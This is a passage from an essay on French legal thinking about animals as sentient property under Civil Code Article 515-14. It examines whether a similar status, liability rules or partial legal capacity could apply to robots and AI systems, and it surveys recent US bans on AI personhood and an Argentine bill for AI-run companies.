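Even so, her reasoning matches one official account of the reform rather well. The justice ministry had appealed to the emotional value of animals, and a robot can have that kind of value without feeling anything. Bensoussan mentions Japanese families who held traditional funerals for Aibo, Sony's robot dog, once nobody could repair it, at which the officiant addressed the spirit inside the machine. Guegan expects French courts to soon compensate owners for grief over a lost robot, as they have for animals since the case of the horse Lunus.

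The workshop is decent evidence that people dislike hurting something that looks alive, but no evidence that Pleo has interests of its own. A law based on attachment would also protect a charming toy before a far more capable system with no face or body. Slama accepts that attachment may justify a special status for some animals or things, but finds it insufficient for fundamental rights. Xavier Bioy, another French jurist he discusses, is harsher about "technoprophètes" who think the law should follow appearances.

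### Loiseau's chimera

Grégoire Loiseau, a specialist in civil law, uses the animal reform as a warning. His target, in a 2018 article that called robot personhood a "monstruosité juridique" (a legal monstrosity), was the Parliament's electronic person. Slama sets out the objection, which goes like this:

1. In French law only a thing can be an object of rights, and so only a thing can have an owner.
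2. The proposal would turn the robot into a subject of law, which could owe damages.
3. Making the robot a person would not end anyone's ownership of it.
4. The robot would then be a subject and an object of law at once, a "chimère, mi-personne mi-chose" (half person, half thing).
5. A creature like that would corrupt the person–thing division, and with it the order of values that ranks persons above things.

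Loiseau also criticizes the proposal's test for which robots would qualify. It relied on the robot having a physical body, even a minimal one, which he finds too vague to mean much.

According to Slama, Loiseau sees the animal reform as the first step in the wrong direction and robot personhood as its continuation, and fears that robot personhood would throw the law into disorder. Slama cites "article 515-17" of the Civil Code here, a misprint for 515-14. The citation is in brackets in Slama's own sentence, so Loiseau may not have cited the article by number.

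The objection is strong against a robot that someone owns and that also owes debts in its own name. It does not apply to companies, because shareholders own shares and not the company itself. The Parliament's proposal did not explain how a robot could be separated from its owner in a similar way. The objection is much weaker as a criticism of the animal reform, because a cow under Article 515-14 is property with no rights or duties, and so is not partly a person.

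The reform supports the warning better as an example of how one legal change encourages the next. Jean Glavany had called his amendment a foot in the door, and in March 2018 the Toulon conference proposed making pets legal persons. Loiseau expects something similar with robots. He fears that once they have a social role, people will draw on human rights for their benefit. Marie-Anne Frison-Roche, another critic whom Slama discusses, connects robot personhood with surrogacy, which in her view treats a woman as a thing. She argues that if the distinction between persons and things disappears, weak human beings will become the things of strong ones. Her argument is about that distinction in general and does not depend on what the Civil Code says about animals.

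Marie Potus also prefers caution in her chapter on humanoid robots, in the Lyon collection edited by Grangeon and Françoise. She thinks it is more prudent to keep treating such robots as things, as the law now does, than to make them subjects of law, although their resemblance to humans makes that tempting.

### A robot that nobody owns

Slama, a law professor at Grenoble, responds to Loiseau by considering a different kind of robot, a future machine with consciousness and reason. He argues that the law should recognise such a machine as a subject, with a personality suited to its abilities. It would then no longer be anyone's property, but the law would still divide the world into subjects and property. Slama also questions whether the law needs to divide the world in two, as French students learn to do with legal essays.

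This resolves the chimera only for a machine that nobody has built. Loiseau was attacking a plan for robots that companies would make and sell, and Slama does not show that such a robot could be both a person and a possession. The two positions are compatible, since someone could reject the electronic person of 2017 and still want to free a conscious android.

The formula that France adopted for animals does not fit Slama's answer either. He compares the exclusion of robots with the historical exclusion of slaves, women and religious minorities, and does not think a robot's greater capacity for work could justify forced labour. His android would earn wages, pay for the damage it caused from its own funds, and have a right to electricity. The law would protect its memory more carefully than its body, because the android could replace its parts.

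He does not require the robot to be sentient to count as a person, whereas Article 515-14 recognises animals as sentient without making them persons. He leaves open whether such machines could feel pain, and remarks that a ban on torture might mean little for one that could not, except as protection against psychological harm.

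## Would the same formula work for an AI system?

People who cite Article 515-14 in favour of a legal status for AI rarely set out their reasoning in full. Guegan comes closest, and the argument goes roughly like this:

1. France gave animals a status between thing and person.
2. It did so because animals have a trait that matters in law but falls short of what makes a person.
3. AI systems have a comparable trait, or may come to have one.
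4. French law could therefore give AI systems a comparable status.

Parliament could pass such a clause for AI systems without first showing that they resemble animals. Audit (2024), in *Faut-il conférer la personnalité juridique aux (robots) androïdes ?*, mentions that New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. Nobody had to show that the river shares some trait with people. The French precedent can still offer a reason to pass the clause, because consistency favours doing the same for machines that resemble animals in the relevant respect, but this argument holds only if the machines do resemble them.

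### What France is a precedent for

The first premise is false if "status" means a legal category, because the law committee considered and rejected an intermediate category in 2014. Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, describes one such category. Some legal theorists would make animals "nonpersonal subjects of law", with only the right to have their interests weighed whenever a legal decision affects them. Animals in France do not have this right. Mocanu thinks activists are justified in complaining that reforms like France's have changed animals' status only formally.

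A defender of the premise can reply that how the law treats animals matters more than how it classifies them. Animals are property, but the law treats them unlike any other property, and perhaps that is enough to give them an intermediate status. This defense supports a narrower conclusion, however. Since the special treatment comes mostly from statutes other than the 2015 law, France becomes a precedent for passing protective laws about an unusual kind of property, which advocates could seek for AI directly.

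### Sentience, life and intelligence

The article describes animals as living and sentient. No robot is alive, but that doesn't rule out the comparison, because life alone counts for little in property law. A lettuce is alive, for example, and nobody has proposed removing it from the category of goods. The reason to restrain an animal's owner is that the animal can feel, and the same reason would apply to a machine that could feel.

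Most proposals for the legal status of robots rest on something other than sentience. Bensoussan relies on the robot's freedom to decide, and Guegan on its intelligence. Desmoulin Canselier looked for signs that the law gives weight to intelligence in animals, and the best example she found was a 2010 European directive on animal experiments. It extended protection to octopuses and other cephalopods, which are known for their cognitive abilities. It also ruled out experiments on great apes in principle, because they are the species closest to humans and have the most advanced social and behavioural skills.

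The directive is probably the strongest evidence for basing legal status on intelligence, but it is weaker than it looks. Campaigners for invertebrates had treated an octopus's intelligence as a reason to presume that it was sentient and could suffer. The directive also did not give any animal legal personality. Desmoulin Canselier concludes that legal personality is not based on intelligence, and her survey of liability law supports this. Owners are liable for damage their animals cause, however intelligent the animals are, and a machine's autonomy does not reduce the liability of its owner or user.

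Another problem with autonomy is that the term is vague. Audit distinguishes four senses of the word. In the weakest, taken from an international safety standard, a factory arm that repeats the same movements all day is arguably autonomous. In the strongest, a robot acquires skills after its sale that its designers never planned. Legislators who wanted to give a status to "autonomous" systems would have to choose between these senses. The French parliament avoided the equivalent problem by ascribing sentience to every animal, sponges included. A similar blanket statement about AI is hard to imagine because it would cover systems as simple as spam filters.

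### The dispute over AI sentience in late 2026

If sentience is the right trait, the third premise depends on whether AI systems have it or might acquire it. Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, writes in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. He also cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that machines would have "inner experience" of some kind within ten years. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published research on structures inside its model that resemble emotions and affect its behaviour. The researchers cautioned that the findings do not establish whether the model feels anything.

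On 8 October Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, effective from 12 November. According to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026), the ban covers only extreme cases, and the company says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He later called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control (TechSpot, December 2026).

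Unlike the first sentence of Article 515-14, which states what animals are but restrains nobody, Anthropic's ban restrains people without any claim about what the model is. Suleyman's objection about control concerns what companies teach their models, so it is weaker against a law that only forbids owners to do certain things.

It is therefore defensible to say that AI systems may come to have sentience, but unproven that they have it now. The French Parliament could write Article 515-14 in the present tense because hardly anyone in the debates denied that animals feel. A sentence declaring AI systems sentient in 2026 would assert something that many specialists doubt. Rost prefers the British approach to animals, in which a standing committee advises Parliament as the science changes. This seems a better model than the French one for an open question.

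### Who pays when an animal or a machine does harm

Even if a machine had the right trait, the French formula would do nothing for people injured by the machine. The European Parliament proposed electronic persons to compensate such people.

French law deals with harm by animals separately, in Article 1243 of the Civil Code, which makes an animal's owner, or whoever is using it, liable for the damage it causes, even if it had strayed or escaped. Article 1242 makes people liable for things in their charge. The courts call the liable person the "gardien" (keeper), meaning whoever has the use, control and direction of the thing, and presume that this is the owner unless the owner shows that someone else had taken over. Article 1243 is therefore the relevant model for treating robots like animals when they cause accidents, though Article 1242 already has mostly the same effect. Audit notes the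 irony that liability for things was invented to deal with machines.

Machines that learn raise real difficulties. Audit examines who is in control of a robot that acts on its own initiative, and considers a distinction that French courts drew in the 1950s in a case about a bottle of liquid oxygen. The user was liable for how people handled the bottle, and the manufacturer for what was inside it. This distinction works badly for a robot because its internal software also governs its movements. But these difficulties mostly concern which of several people should bear the loss in the end, and the victim can still sue the owner.

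The manufacturer may also be liable if the robot lacks the safety that people can legitimately expect. In 2020 Audit thought that manufacturers would often escape liability for behaviour that a robot had learned after its sale, unless they could have foreseen the danger and programmed the robot to avoid it. The European Union has since adopted a new directive on defective products, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and makes a product's ability to keep learning relevant to whether it is defective.

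### A care robot under four rules

Audit gives the example of a robot that looks after a frail old person. It detects that she is dehydrated, finds the tap dry and sets off for a shop to buy water, although nobody programmed it for a water cut. Suppose she owns the robot, and on its way out it knocks over a visitor and breaks his wrist. The table compares how different rules would treat this accident and four other events. Partial legal capacity, in the last column, is legal personhood limited to certain rights or duties, here the capacity to hold money and owe damages.

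| Event | Ordinary thing | Clause copied from Article 515-14 | Copied clause and a separate protective law | Partial legal capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner sells the robot | Legal | Legal | Legal, perhaps with duties on the buyer | Legal, unless the statute ends ownership of the robot |
| The owner's creditor seizes it | Usually legal | Usually legal | The law could forbid it, as it does for pets | The creditor can take the robot, but not money that belongs to the robot |
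| It injures a visitor | The owner pays, and perhaps the manufacturer | The same | The same | The robot's fund pays; the statute decides whether the owner must pay too |
| The owner beats it | Legal | Legal | An offence | Legal, unless the robot also has a right not to be damaged |
| The owner erases it | Legal | Legal | Depends on whether the law covers erasure | The statute must decide this, and who settles the robot's debts |

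On its own, the copied clause changes nothing in any row, and it might create a small problem. It would place robots under the property regime, but Article 1242, which applies to "things", is in a different book of the Code. If the clause implied that robots were no longer things, a defence lawyer could argue that Article 1242 no longer covered them. This problem does not arise for animals because Article 1243 names them. A court would probably reject the argument, but a careful drafter would add a line to rule it out.

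A law protecting AI systems would work just as well without a sentience clause, as the offence of cruelty to animals did before 2015. Desmoulin Canselier wondered in a footnote whether lawmakers might one day protect intelligent machines even from their owners, but left the matter to lawyers' imagination. A blow to a dog hurts the dog, but the software that runs a care robot may be on a distant server that also controls a thousand other robots, and it may not register the blow. The law would therefore have to specify whether it protected the robot's body, the software or one running copy of the software.

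Erasure is harder still. Desmoulin Canselier observes that intelligent machines lack the uniqueness that gives something lasting value. The court in Vannes relied on that uniqueness when it called the dog Delgado irreplaceable. Erasing a robot does little harm if the owner can restore it from last night's backup. But the comparison with Delgado is closer if the robot has spent three years learning its owner's habits and nobody kept a copy, though the owner may still be the only one harmed.

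Partial legal capacity could make the robot itself liable for the visitor's broken wrist, but this might not benefit the visitor. Under Article 1242, he can claim against the owner's whole estate. If the statute made the robot liable instead of the owner, he could recover only what was in the robot's fund. Mocanu quotes the reasoning of the European Commission's experts on liability, who were unconvinced by personhood because a claimant can't recover anything from a defendant without assets. Being able to owe money also wouldn't protect the robot from being beaten.

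### Rival designs

Xavier Bioy proposed a design that needs neither personhood nor a new category. Bioy (2013), in *Vers un statut juridique des androïdes ?*, argues that androids already have a status, that of things, and that the law can protect some things more than others. Human corpses, for example, receive respect although they are not persons. He rejects analogies between the android and human beings, and thinks the law should protect it only in so far as it serves them. His model is the prosthesis. A prosthesis can be a good and still be beyond the reach of creditors, and a person whose prosthesis breaks in an accident can claim for bodily injury. In 1999 a court in Lille extended this thinking to a guide dog, which it described as a "living prosthesis" and a person by destination. (The phrase is modelled on the old rule that made a plough immovable because it served the land.)

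This suits the care robot rather well. The old woman's creditors could not take it, and a stranger who smashed it would owe her more than its price. Bioy admits that such analogies soon reach their limits. One limit here is that a robot the law protects as part of its owner has no protection against her. If machines ever can suffer, they would need that protection most, and the Penal Code gives it to animals.

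Mocanu starts from partial legal capacity, or *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*. German jurists defined it in the 1930s, and the idea then served to strip Jews of their rights. After the war, courts kept using it in rulings on unborn children and on companies awaiting registration. It appeals as a model for AI because lawmakers could add each legal capacity only as the entity's function justifies it. If they granted full personhood, they would have to justify every right they withheld, such as a robot's rights as a worker. Mocanu would go further and treat personhood as a gradient, placing each entity according to the number and kind of its rights and duties. To prevent abuse, she suggests registers that record what AI systems are for.

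Mocanu also separates passive personhood, the claims that others must respect, from active personhood, the power to perform legal acts such as signing a contract. This distinction greatly weakens the comparison with animals, because a cow could use only the passive kind, while a robot that orders its owner's groceries but feels nothing could use only the active kind. She warns that the analogy with animals suggests ranking every entity on a single scale by its resemblance to humans. Her gradient is better at describing the possible answers than at choosing between them, since it does not specify which capacities a care robot should have.

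Audit would keep robots as property and write special liability rules for them. He finds that existing French law has difficulties with autonomous robots, but that these are not insurmountable and personhood is not a useful way to resolve them. He also worries that once a humanoid machine is a person of some kind, it will gradually gain the rights of human persons, even if lawyers never intended that. He does not rule out personhood in the distant future. For compensating victims, his design seems the best of the three, because it addresses the liability problem directly and keeps responsibility with people who have assets. It would not protect a machine that can suffer, but a protective law could be added later without changing the liability rules.

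### Laws that refuse or grant a status

Legislators who have considered legal personhood for AI have mostly rejected it. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, 2026) lists four American states that have banned it: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Lawmakers have introduced similar bills in twelve states since 2022. Tennessee's ban became law in April and, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, computer hardware and any type of machine from the definition of "person". Idaho's law denies personhood to animals and the environment as well as AI, and public discussion at the time was mainly about animals and the environment.

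Some newer bills do the opposite of Article 515-14 and declare that AI systems are not sentient. A bill in the Ohio Legislature, not among the four that have become law, would declare them "nonsentient entities" for all purposes under state law. Senator Thani Soilihi's objection that a statute should not lay down what is true could also be made against this bill. But the bill would attach rules to its declaration, which the French parliament did not do. Alexander and Caviola report that bills of this type bar AI systems from marrying, owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for harm.

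In March 2026, Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 for a bill to ban legal personhood for AI. Its sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", a sensible aim that lawmakers can pursue without ruling on consciousness. Rost objects that none of the state measures has an expiry date or provides for scientific review, and suggests that Oklahoma could have required its legislators to renew the ban after ten years. Alexander and Caviola also think the bans are premature, although they doubt that today's large language models should be legal persons. They argue that an advanced AI agent with its own money might respond to fines, but concede that it could also use property rights to accumulate power. A company could also create huge numbers of digital persons by copying one.

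Argentina may partly go the other way. On 29 May 2026 its government sent Congress a bill to reform company law, according to the law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. The bill would create a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots, according to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026). The corporation could sign contracts and hold assets without human shareholders, but a human would still have to answer for its debts. The company, not the software, would be the legal person, which is closer to Bensoussan's precedent than to anything in French animal law. Ybarra's *Senado* (2026) reports that the bill stalled for a time before a Senate committee took it up again in August.
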